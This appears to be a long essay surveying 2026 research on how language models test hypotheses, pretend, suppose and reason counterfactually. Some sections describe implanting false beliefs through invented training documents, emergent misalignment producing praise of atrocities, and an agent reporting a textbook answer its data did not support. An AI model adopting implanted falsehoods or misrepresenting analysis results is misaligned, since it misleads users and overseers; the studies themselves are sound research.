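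A tester also has to know how uncertain its conjecture is. Hugging Face measured this in 2026 with a version of the card game Eleusis, in which a player discovers a secret rule by seeing which cards it allows. Each turn, the models stated a tentative rule and their confidence in it, and could make a formal guess. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Players lost one point for each turn they waited and two for a wrong guess, so a player with accurate confidence should guess once it is two-thirds sure. Most models waited until they reported 80 or 90%, which partly made up for their overconfidence. GPT 5.2 Pro was well calibrated but too cautious, waiting an average of 4.6 turns after it had found the right rule.

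### The newest models

These models are now a generation or more old. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) gave current models a harder task. Each problem is a simulated system with hidden equations, such as two populations that compete for food the model cannot observe directly. The model has a budget for experiments and writes its hypothesis as a short program. Software then fits the program's coefficients to the results. The final program has to predict the results of experiments the model never saw, including interventions, much longer runs and conditions outside the normal range. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 problems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models each solved between 17 and 24.

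In 55% of the failures, the model had collected enough data, since the true equations would have passed if fitted to the experiments it had run. Ji and colleagues also swapped data between models. GPT-6 Astra's equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to a failing model's experiments, while the failing models' equations passed in 11 of 197 when fitted to GPT-6 Astra's experiments.

Two attempts at ecological problems show the difference. GPT-6 Astra took measurements that revealed exactly two hidden food stores, fitted models with one store and with two as results came in, and submitted one that predicted well. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its equations until their error on its own experiments had fallen by 76%, but their error on the unseen tests rose from 0.29 to 126. The revised equations let a population grow without limit above a certain size, which none of its experiments at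 low food levels had reached. DeepSeek had tested its hypothesis only where it already fitted, and Ji and colleagues conclude that models should test a candidate "where it could fail rather than where it was fitted", which is close to Popper's advice.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness earlier in the process, in how models design experiments. Models had to discover which variables directly affect an outcome. The reliable way to do this is a controlled experiment, which changes one variable while holding the others fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the right variables in 14 of 15 problems when it was given the results of controlled experiments, and in 9 when it was given the results of uncontrolled ones. When it had to design the experiments itself, it rarely controlled them. Three models that had run no controlled experiments ran between 2.7 and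 4.5 per problem after they were given a written five-step procedure. They then solved 87%, 73% and 40% of the problems, while GPT-6 Astra solved 100% without the procedure.

The two studies found different sources of difficulty, probably because their tasks make different demands. In *Unsatz*, even randomly chosen experiments usually contained enough information to fit the true equations, so the hard part was thinking of the equations. In the causal task, an uncontrolled experiment measures a variable's direct and indirect effects together, and a model that mistakes the combined effect for the direct one will identify the wrong variables as direct causes. GPT-6 Astra does well at both tasks, so neither weakness is common to all language models.

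A model may also run a sensible analysis and then ignore the result. Zhang and Li (*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, 2026) asked agents questions about gene activity in single cells. Agents using Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it. Zhang and Li then edited the data to remove or reverse the evidence for the right answer. They credited an agent only if it answered correctly at first, changed or qualified its answer when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. The Claude agents scored 41% on this measure. One agent, asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels, noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the data and answered PECAM1 anyway.

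Someone with good reasons for a belief shouldn't always drop it because of one odd dataset. A biologist who found PECAM1 missing would suspect an error in the file before doubting the textbook, but should then report a problem with the data instead of presenting the textbook answer as the result of the analysis. In ten tasks about genes, hiding the genes' names raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently follow the data, but did so much less often when they recognised the genes and had prior beliefs about them.

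### Machines that do science

Machines tested scientific hypotheses long before language models. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed from 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. It generated candidate structures and eliminated those that didn't match the spectrum, but it didn't choose which measurements to make. Adam, a robot scientist that Ross King and colleagues presented in 2009, also chose its experiments. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism to propose which genes were responsible for certain enzymes and to predict how yeast without each gene would grow on different nutrients. It then grew the strains with laboratory robots and compared the results with its predictions. Because Adam's hypotheses and rules were explicit, its makers could see which hypothesis each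 experiment was meant to test.

Research agents built on language models are more flexible, but it is harder to see what they are testing. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran three models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific fields. They took a sample of the records and labelled each step with a category such as hypothesis, test, evidence or revision. In 68% of the sampled records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it, and in 53% it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. In 26%, the agent revised a belief because something had refuted it.

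An agent whose first hypothesis was right would have had nothing to revise, so the last figure does not mean that the agents ignored three refutations out of four. Agents may also have changed their minds and acted on the change without writing it down. The finding about unused results is harder to explain away, although GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are now old models.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents an agent that has to record how its credences change. It runs on GPT-5.5 and keeps a registry of hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the model states an initial credence and what it would expect to observe, then runs simulations and states a new credence after each piece of evidence. The registry lets the model mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. It also rejects any change in credence without evidence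 that the model has certified as sound.

In one task, the agent had to explain the arrangement that a particular simulation method predicts for two kinds of metal atom in a family of crystals. It proposed that the arrangement depended on whether the two metals had compatible electronic distortions (Jahn–Teller effects). It gave this explanation, which a textbook might suggest, a credence of 0.50, then lowered that to 0.14 on evidence from its simulations. The agent refined the idea into one about how the two metals share electrons, and dropped it after its credence fell from 0.58 to 0.18. It then turned to the other metal in the crystal, which became part of its final rule. Its credence in another conjecture, that differences in the atoms' size and bonding could produce an ordered arrangement, rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests. In each of the three tasks, the agent checked its final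 rule by predicting the structures of compounds it hadn't examined when it formed the rule.

The agent was less severe with hypotheses it favoured, and refuted none that started with a credence above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that these hypotheses may have deserved their high credences, or the agent may not have tested them hard enough. Many of them combined earlier hypotheses that already had evidence behind them, which supports the first explanation. However, combined hypotheses started at an average credence of 0.81, so a typical one could count as supported without its credence rising.

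A comparison agent with the same model and tools but no registry spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating a belief. This partly reflects the counting method, which included only written updates. Only the registry required an agent to write updates down, so the comparison agent may have updated its beliefs without recording it.

### Who holds the hypothesis

When the registry lists the Jahn–Teller hypothesis with a credence of 0.14, the hypothesis could belong to GPT-5.5, to the registry, or to both together. It can't belong to the model's weights alone, because they didn't change during the run and nobody knew the results beforehand. The registry alone is also a poor candidate, because it compares a number with a threshold and would do the same if the words of the hypothesis were replaced with "G0034". The instance that carried out the run is much more plausible, because it proposes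 the hypothesis, works out what would count against it, picks the test and decides how far the credence should move.

The registry supplies a lasting record and some discipline. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes down a museum's address and looks it up whenever he wants to go there. They argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for other people, so the entry is part of his belief. The registry could likewise be part of the agent's hypothesis, if the agent consults it and relies on what it finds. But this agent also kept its conversation history, so it may have had its own copy of everything. Researchers could find out by secretly changing the stored credence from 0.14 to 0.9. If the agent started building on the Jahn–Teller idea again, the registry would be part of how it holds the hypothesis.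 If it remembered the simulations and corrected the entry, the registry would be more like a diary of what the agent already remembers.

Other systems divide the work differently between the language model and the surrounding program. Adam had no language model, so its program held the hypotheses. In *EvoSCM* (2026), the hypothesis is a causal model that runs as a program outside the language model and makes predictions, and the agent can change the program's structure when those predictions fail. The surrounding program handles one of the four parts of testing, deriving what would count against the hypothesis. In Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent, nearly everything depends on the language model. On one task, the agent proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run with GPT-5.5 and four with the older GPT-4.1. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran its calculations but never connected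 the results to any of them.

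## Supposing and pretending without believing

To work out what would count against a hypothesis, a tester has to suppose that it is true and see what follows, even if she doesn't believe it. Similarly, a mathematician who wants to prove that no fraction equals the square root of 2 supposes that some fraction does and derives a contradiction, without ever believing the premise. A system that could reason only from its beliefs could do neither, and one that came to believe whatever it supposed would soon have many false beliefs. By the age of two, children play elaborate games of make-believe, in which they suppose things without believing them. Attempts to explain these games have produced a detailed account of how someone can reason from a premise without believing it.

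### A banana for a telephone

A small boy holds a banana to his ear and pretends to have a telephone conversation. In 1987 the psychologist Alan Leslie asked how a child can think of a banana as a telephone without becoming confused about bananas. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, the philosophers Nichols and Stich answered by proposing that the mind has a Possible World Box in addition to a belief box and a desire box. This third box holds representations of what the world would be like if some assumption were true, whether or not the person believes it or wants it to be true.

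The game begins when the premise "This is a telephone", referring to the banana, goes into the new box. Very little follows from that premise alone, so the boy's other beliefs go in too, including that people hold telephones to their ears. Some of these beliefs, such as that he is holding a banana, contradict the premise, so the mechanism that normally updates his beliefs when he learns something new removes them from the box. In AGM terms, he revises a copy of his beliefs and leaves the original unchanged.

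The inference machinery that works on beliefs then works on the copy. In one of Leslie's experiments, a child pretends to fill two toy cups with tea, and the experimenter turns one of them upside down and shakes it. When asked which cup is empty, two-year-olds point to the one that was turned over, although both cups have been empty throughout. Adults make harder inferences within a pretence. When Nichols and Stich asked students to pretend to be in a fast-food restaurant, one "cashier" correctly gave $15.15 in change from $20 for an order of $4.85. Other details of a pretence don't follow from anything. A "waiter" in a fancier restaurant brought a guest a sword to cut his lamb chops, then accidentally beheaded the guest's companion with it. Nichols and Stich attribute such embellishments to a separate mechanism.

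They also explain why pretenders act. The boy has a real desire to behave roughly as he would if the banana were a telephone, and a real belief that if it were one, he would hold it to his ear. So only a conditional passes from the Possible World Box to the belief box. One student, asked to pretend she had heard a suspicious noise in the basement, picked up a real telephone and dialled 911, but made sure the call didn't go through.

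The premise itself never enters the belief box, a separation Nichols and Stich call cognitive quarantine. This is why the boy doesn't conclude that he has spoken to his father or that some bananas are telephones. *On the relation between pretense and belief* gives the example of a child who "spills" pretend tea and doesn't expect the table to be wet. The quarantine is partial, because players remember afterwards what they pretended and pretending can cause real emotions. When a friend suggested pretending that a monster was coming, one four-year-old refused because it was too scary.

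Nichols and Stich interpret Robert Gordon and John Barker as putting the premise among the beliefs themselves, as a special "imaginary" belief, rather than in a separate store. Either design could work in a machine, provided that something keeps the premise from being used as an ordinary belief.

### What a pretending machine should do

A user might ask a language model for a story set in a Spain whose capital is Barcelona. If the model can suppose this without believing it, it should reason from the premise. A character who wants to protest outside the parliament might travel to Barcelona, but Spain should still border Portugal. When the user ends the story and asks how to visit the real parliament, the model should direct them to Madrid.

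These two abilities are not enough for pretending, because a model could have both by changing its belief twice, believing the answer is Barcelona during the story and Madrid afterwards. A model that is pretending should also mark the premise as false during the story. This is hard to see in its behaviour, since a model that plays its part well will still say "Barcelona". Researchers can look for the mark in the model's activations, or interrupt the story with a challenge and see which claims the model defends.

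### Cakes at 450 degrees

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared ways of getting a model to treat a falsehood as true. One of their 24 falsehoods was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F. For each falsehood, they had another model write 20 prompts, each as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best. They also trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the falsehood for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. Finally, they tried editing individual facts directly in the model's weights, which worked poorly throughout.

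They wanted to measure belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted fact resembles one the model learned in ordinary training. It has three parts:

- Generality: The model should use the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. In the cake example, the researchers asked for the code for a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.
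- Robustness: The model should keep the fact under scrutiny. The researchers told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.
- Inner representation: The model's activations for the fact should resemble those for true statements.

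Llama 3.3 70B used most of the falsehoods in indirect tasks, whether it had learned them from a prompt or from documents. When researchers challenged it, the prompted model often abandoned the falsehood, while the model trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger, citing details from the invented documents. Giving a trained model more time to reason made hardly any difference. A Qwen model trained on the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

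Even after training, models were much less consistent in treating falsehoods as true when these contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. We would expect this if beliefs form a web, as Quine argued, because a law of gravity is connected to far more beliefs than the right temperature for a cake is.

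The prompted model reasoned from the premise and dropped it when told to say what it really believed, as a pretender would. But the prompts were written to persuade, and nothing in them told the model to pretend. Someone who reads a persuasive article and gives up its claim at the first objection may have believed it weakly. The model's activations might have shown whether it was pretending or weakly believing, but by the measure of standard truth probes, they didn't mark the premise as false. The probes classified most of the prompted falsehoods as true and the real facts as false, just as they did after training.

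To test implanted falsehoods more strictly, Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in a smaller model and trained new probes specifically to tell false from true. These probes caught most of the falsehoods. They missed only some of the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. Of these, they missed all those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

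The researchers warn that a model may believe a statement yet represent it differently from other statements it believes. They found that one of the new probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The hypothetical features may mean that the model represented the implanted falsehoods somewhat like suppositions. The normality features played a role because the invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do.

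### Playing Darwin

A historical role is a clearer case of pretence, because the model is told whom to play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 personas, ten historical figures such as Darwin and five typical characters of a particular period. For each persona, they wrote false statements that it would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on the same topics that it would have rejected.

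A truth probe scored the statements on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. The researchers also had the model assert a persona's false belief in character, then told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. In a separate test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the false belief.

Telling a model to play a persona changed what it said but hardly changed the truth readings. The researchers then compared three kinds of training. In imitation training, the model learned from 300 questions answered in character. Character training, which was more thorough, began with a short description of the persona's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted the description over its usual ones, and finished with the character's reflections on itself.

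The third kind of training produced emergent misalignment, which is broadly malicious behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The "evil" persona of the model trained on insecure code is one example. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice and tested it on false statements about 13 subjects. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift in truth reading | False claims defended | False claims used in reasoning |
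|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

For emergent misalignment, the shift is for the claims that moved the most, which were about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. The two percentages cover all 13 subjects.

After imitation training, the model identified itself as the persona 98.4% of the time, but it usually gave up the persona's false beliefs when challenged. In 64.9% of cases it defended truths that the persona would have accepted, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge. It often stayed in character while retracting a false belief, so a model playing Darwin might concede, as Darwin, that there is no aether.

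This suggests the model still treated the aether as false, but it isn't good pretending. A human actor who knows there is no aether would keep defending it in character. Quarantine keeps the game from affecting belief, but here the model's ordinary view of physics seems to have affected the game. The challenge mentioned experts whom Darwin could not have known, so the model may also have taken it as an invitation to stop playing.

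A high rate of defence is just as ambiguous, because character training might have changed what the model takes to be true or made it better at playing a character. The truth readings suggest some change in belief. So does the Llama model's denial of modern truths, which rose by 37.5 percentage points after this training. The shift of 0.124 also comes from an earlier layer than the 0.28 for emergent misalignment. In the later layer, character training raised the personas' false beliefs by 0.201 relative to falsehoods the personas would have rejected, so the two kinds of training probably differ less than the table suggests.

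Sturgeon and colleagues propose that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. In support of this, the misaligned model defended its false claims more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%), while models without the harmful training defended the truths more often. The change was still far from complete, since only 6% of the misaligned model's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, and a shift of 0.28 is little more than a quarter of the distance between the average falsehood and the average truth.

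### Words for falsehood in the activations

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. Their results for the model before this training are more informative about supposition.

They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make the model more likely to write. At each point, they counted how many of the top ten words were ones like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The average count was 0.534 just after the model had read a false statement in the marked part of the prompt, compared with 0.007 after a true one, so the model marked the premise as false. When the unmodified model went along with a false statement, it nearly always said that the statement came from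 the prompt. After a user had objected twice, it still asserted the falsehood in only 0.6% of conversations.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about roughly a thousand facts, putting each document's fact in the marked part of the prompt. Afterwards, the average count was 0.013 for new false statements and 0.010 for true ones. The model kept asserting the false statements after two objections in 47% of conversations. A further round of training, which rewarded the model for using the statement without mentioning the prompt, raised this to 55%. The researchers acknowledge that this reward may simply have taught the model not to say where the statement came from.

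The trained model looks much more like a believer, but the count is not a complete measure of belief. After the first round of training, the count didn't predict which statements the model would keep (a correlation of 0.03). After the second round, the model was less likely to keep statements with higher counts (a correlation of −0.37).

The training taught the model to accept whatever was in the marked part of the prompt, but it also made the model worse at marking falsehoods elsewhere. For false statements in the rest of the system prompt, the average count fell from 1.74 to about 0.3.

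To test whether the model could still tell what was real, Sutradhar and Roger asked it whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones were real or fictional. Its score was the average probability it gave to "real" for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so perfect discrimination scores 1. The unmodified model scored 0.992 with well-known fictions such as Hogwarts, and 0.938 with names the researchers had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite. It therefore wasn't relying only on a memorised list of famous fictions.

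The researchers also tested 25 models they had trained, each on documents about a single false claim. These models still recognised famous fictions fairly well, with an average score of 0.925, but scored only 0.620 on the made-up names. On average, they gave a made-up thing a 34% chance of being real, up from less than 1%. The model trained on the marked statements did better, scoring 0.842. People who have been misinformed about one subject don't usually start believing in unrelated things that don't exist. Training the models to believe one falsehood seems to have made them more credulous in general, which a supposition in the prompt would not do.

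### Truth, plausibility or the answer that fits

Slocum and colleagues found that truth probes classified prompted falsehoods as true, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play hardly changed the probes' scores. Both results call for caution because a probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues mention this possibility, and their own figures give it some support. The personas' false beliefs scored 0.43 after imitation training, only 0.05 higher than before, so they started at about 0.38, well above the average falsehood. This may be because claims that educated people once believed are usually more plausible than random false statements.

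Surprising truths could help separate truth from plausibility. Reno is further west than Los Angeles, though most people would guess the opposite. If a model answers this correctly but a probe scores the plausible falsehood higher, the probe isn't reading what the model believes. Some of the existing evidence favours the probes. When challenged, models defended about 7% of low-scoring statements and 27% of high-scoring ones. This link reportedly remained when each score was replaced by how much training had changed it, a change that the statement's original plausibility wouldn't explain. However, the link is weak, with an average correlation of 0.21.

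A probe may also detect which answer fits the situation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to separate right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 11.8%, and the probe's readings also reversed. The probe had evidently been tracking the answer that fit the situation, which is normally the true one.

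Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe that could identify the true answer even on opposite day. They tested it on a conversation in which the model appeared to praise the spiritual power of chakras and finally to call itself a god. The probe's readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but its readings for questions about chakras reversed. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Science fiction stories changed the readings much less.

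The researchers interpret these changes as role-play. The argument between the copies supports this interpretation, since people don't change their minds every time the other person speaks. If the interpretation is right, even an improved truth probe can detect what is true for the character.

These studies might disagree largely because only some of the contexts announced the pretence. The probe readings hardly moved when a model was told to play Darwin, or when it had written a story that was plainly fiction. They reversed when a prompt presented a falsehood as established fact, and when the model had apparently been making strange claims in its own voice. Opposite day is an exception, because the game was announced and the readings still reversed, though only on the simpler probe. Researchers could test this explanation by using one probe on the same false claim in a story, in a convincing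 news report and in the model's own earlier replies. If the explanation is correct, models can pretend without believing when the pretence is announced, but are much worse at this when a conversation drifts into it.

### Role-play all the way down

Ordinary pretence needs a player as well as a character. In the Dungeons & Dragons game that Keeling and Street describe, the woman who plays the queen wants an enjoyable evening and has her own beliefs about how the queen would behave. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that a chatbot has any such player. On their view, the helpful assistant is a role just as Darwin is, and "it is role-play all the way down". The chatbot says that Paris is the capital of France because a knowledgeable assistant would say so. If its training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it may say that France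 are the champions. It is then only playing a knowledgeable person from an earlier time, not making a sincere mistake as a person who said this would be.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot never settles on one character, and that at each point it could continue as any of the many characters that fit the conversation so far. They support this with the game of 20 Questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its answers, so it can't have been thinking of one object all along.

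The example works well for objects and characters, because nothing in the text or the weights determines which one the chatbot must choose. It works less well for facts, since a chatbot asked repeatedly for the capital of France will keep saying "Paris". Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue, and many models now write out reasoning that could serve this purpose. They wrote mainly about the base model, before the post-training that makes the assistant much more stable than other roles.

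The experiments on pretence also count against treating all roles alike. After imitation training, models defended their personas' false beliefs, such as Darwin's belief in the aether, far less often than their true ones. If Darwin and the assistant were equally superficial roles, a model playing Darwin should defend both kinds of belief equally readily. A model also needs modern knowledge to play Darwin, since it has to avoid mentioning DNA. Darwin didn't have this knowledge, and the model uses it in many roles, as a human playing a role uses what she knows.

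Shanahan and colleagues could reply that this knowledge belongs to the assistant, which is the role the model has practised most. The results of character training fit this reply, because with enough training a model defended another character's beliefs most of the time. But if training can entrench a role this firmly, calling it a role does not rule out belief. A state that guides answers in many roles, survives challenges and leads the model to mark contrary claims as false functions in many of the ways a belief does.

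Shanahan (2024) later took a softer line in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, but still held that a simple chatbot lacks belief in the fullest sense because it can't check what it says against the world and correct itself. Tools gradually close this gap. When an agent plays an assistant who sends an e-mail, a real e-mail arrives. A model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F could discover its mistake if it controlled an oven and could see the burnt result, though a model that was only pretending would not have made a mistake.

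## Counterfactuals and possibility

A counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if something had been different, such as "If Philip II had not moved his court to Madrid, Spain would have a different capital". Someone considering this claim supposes that the court never moved while still believing that it did, much as a child playing make-believe keeps the pretence separate from belief. Unlike a story made up in a game, though, a counterfactual can be wrong. It would be wrong to say, for example, that Spain would not border Portugal if the court had stayed where it was. To reason well about counterfactuals, a system has to work out what would have changed and what would have stayed the same.

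Counterfactual reasoning differs from revising beliefs on evidence. If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, because we know Kennedy was shot. It doesn't follow that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have, since that would require a second assassin standing by. A system that could only revise its beliefs could work out who else might have fired the shot, but not what would have happened without that shot.

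### The nearest possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 explained counterfactuals with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On their account, "If A had been the case, C would have been" is true if C holds in the worlds most similar to ours among those where A holds. In symbols, it is true in a world w if

f(w, A) ⊆ C

where f(w, A) is the set of A-worlds most similar to w, and C stands for the set of worlds where C is true.

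Adding a detail to a counterfactual can reverse its conclusion. If Philip II had not moved his court to Madrid, Spain might well have a different capital. If he had not moved it but his son had, Madrid might still be the capital. Both can be true because the nearest worlds where Philip does not move the court need not include any where his son does.

Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single most similar world, while Lewis allowed ties. Suppose nobody tosses a certain fair coin. For Stalnaker, either it would have landed heads if tossed or it would have landed tails. For Lewis, neither conditional is true, because worlds where it lands heads and worlds where it lands tails are equally similar to ours.

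Both accounts depend on what makes worlds similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes an objection that Kit Fine raised in 1975. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a faulty wire prevents the war is much more like ours than one in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the differences that make a world less similar to ours. Large violations of the laws of nature matter most, followed by departures from the exact course of history, and then small violations of law. Rough resemblance after the change counts for little or nothing. The faulty wire would require an extra small violation, so the world with the war is closer.

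Lewis's ranking fails in other cases. Someone declines to bet on a coin, and it lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" seems true. But it is true only if the coin still lands heads in the nearest world where the person bets, and the ranking gives little weight to facts that come after the change. Lewis said he wished he knew why such cases came out differently. A simple explanation is that the coin's fall doesn't depend on the bet, so we leave it as it was, whereas whether a war follows does depend on the button. If so, we need to know what causes what before we can say which world is nearest, and a machine can store that information as equations.

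### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the best-known method for computing counterfactuals from equations. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its causes, and a set of background factors with their probabilities. For example, suppose that

exam score = 10 × hours of study + personal factor

where the personal factor differs from student to student and averages 0.

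Pearl arranges three kinds of question as the rungs of a ladder. Seeing is predicting one thing from another, such as a student's likely score from the fact that they studied for five hours. Doing is predicting the effect of an intervention, such as making a student study for five hours. Imagining is working out what would have happened to a particular student if things had been different, given what actually happened.

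Suppose a student studied for three hours and scored 45. To find out what she would have scored with five hours, Pearl's method takes three steps:

1. Abduction: Use what happened to infer the background factors. Three hours account for 30 points, so her personal factor is 15.
2. Action: Set the hours to five, whatever normally determines them, and leave everything else alone.
3. Prediction: Run the equations again. Her score would have been 10 × 5 + 15 = 65.

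An average student who studies for five hours scores 50. The other 15 points in this student's predicted score come from the evidence about the student, and a system that skipped abduction would miss them. When the evidence doesn't determine the background factors, abduction uses Bayes' rule to assign them probabilities, so the prediction is also a probability.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented drug to show how much the rungs of Pearl's hierarchy can differ. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. All of them survive with the drug, and 70% would survive without it. The drug kills all the other patients, 30% of whom would survive if they didn't take it. Doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom are resistant.

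| Question | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing: what share of patients survive under the doctors' usual choices? | 74% | 32% |
| Doing: what share would survive if the same choice applied to everyone? | 25% | 40% |

The records make the drug look excellent because most of those who received it were resistant, but a randomised trial would show that it kills more people than it saves. Neither the records nor the trial would show whether the drug would have saved a particular untreated patient who died. The model gives a probability of about 2%. This is low because most resistant patients received the drug, and most untreated resistant patients survived anyway, so an untreated patient who died was almost certainly not resistant.

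### What data leave open

Bareinboim and colleagues also proved the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost all structural causal models, data from one rung do not determine the answers on the rungs above, even with more data from that rung or more computing power. Here "almost all" means that if someone chose the model's probabilities at random, the chance of hitting an exception would be zero.

A correlation doesn't establish what effect an intervention would have. Suppose students who study an extra hour score ten points higher on average. The extra study may raise their scores, or keen students may both study more and learn more in class. In the second case, making students study an extra hour would raise their scores by less than ten points on average.

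Experiments leave counterfactuals open in a similar way. Suppose that the personal factor is as likely to be 15 as −15, and likewise for every other value, and that it has no effect on how long students study. Now compare the original equation with one in which long study turns the factor around, perhaps because students who do well on little work get bored:

- below four hours, score = 10 × hours + personal factor
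- from four hours on, score = 10 × hours − personal factor

Both versions predict the same spread of scores across students for any number of hours, even if a teacher assigns the hours at random. But on the second version, the student who scored 45 after three hours would have scored 50 − 15 = 35 after five, rather than 65. An experiment on other students can't show which version is right. Testing her again would help only if her factor stayed the same, which is also an assumption about causes.

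Scientists overcome the limit by making such assumptions. They may know from physics or biology which variables can affect which, and this often lets them infer the effect of an intervention from observations alone. Bareinboim and colleagues quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan, "no causes in, no causes out", which means that causal conclusions require causal assumptions.

### Causes in the training text

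A language model learns which words go with which other words, and Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that he considered beyond the reach of systems that learn only associations, the lowest rung. But the theorem concerns data such as lists of hours and scores. Text also contains sentences like "an extra hour of study adds ten points", reports of randomised trials, and court judgments about whether a driver would have stopped in time if he had been sober. A reader who understands such sentences can learn about causes without doing experiments.

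*Better Think Thrice* (2026), a paper on training models in causal reasoning, is more pessimistic. It argues that models do badly on counterfactual questions because they learn only from factual data, which never shows the outcome that didn't happen. This is a fair description of a collection of exam questions and answers, but less so of text in general, which is full of claims about what would have happened, though many are guesses.

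In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Matej Zečević and colleagues accepted that text contains causal facts, but argued that a model can repeat them without any causal reasoning. They used the term "causal parrots" for models that learn correlations between statements about causes, such as that "altitude" and "temperature" appear together in sentences about one affecting the other, and then repeat the right statement when someone asks.

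Most people learned that smoking causes cancer by being told, so learning a causal fact this way doesn't prevent a model from reasoning with it. Reasoning with the fact, rather than repeating it, requires applying it to cases nobody has written about, and in particular combining it with other facts. Whether a model can do this is an empirical question.

### Remembering, calculating and modelling

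A model could answer a counterfactual question correctly in several ways. Asked whether more people would have survived the *Titanic* if it had carried more lifeboats, it may repeat what historians have written. If the prompt supplies a causal model, such as the equation for exam scores, it can use that to calculate the answer of 65. And if it had learned how study, talent and boredom affect results, it could work out what would have happened to a new student without an equation or a text to copy, and only this would show that it has a causal model of its own.

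In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tried to separate memory from calculation by giving GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks with an unfamiliar rule. One task was addition in base 9, where 14 + 57 is 72 instead of 71. Others included programming in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, and chess with some pieces in different starting positions. The models usually did better than chance under the new rules but considerably worse than under the normal ones. They had evidently learned something more general than specific answers, but their skill partly depended on the usual rules. Most people would also add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9.

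CLadder, a 2023 benchmark by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, tested calculation on all three of Pearl's rungs. Each item described a causal structure and some probabilities in words, then asked a yes-or-no question that a program had already answered by formula. Some of the stories contradicted common sense or used made-up words, so that memory wouldn't help. GPT-4 answered a little over 60% correctly, and about 70% with a prompt that led it through the steps.

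Those models are long out of date. Newer ones probably have much less trouble with stated causal models, since reasoning models came close to the exact probabilities in the simple version of ProteinWorld. Abduction requires the same kind of inference, and the other two steps, action and prediction, are usually easier.

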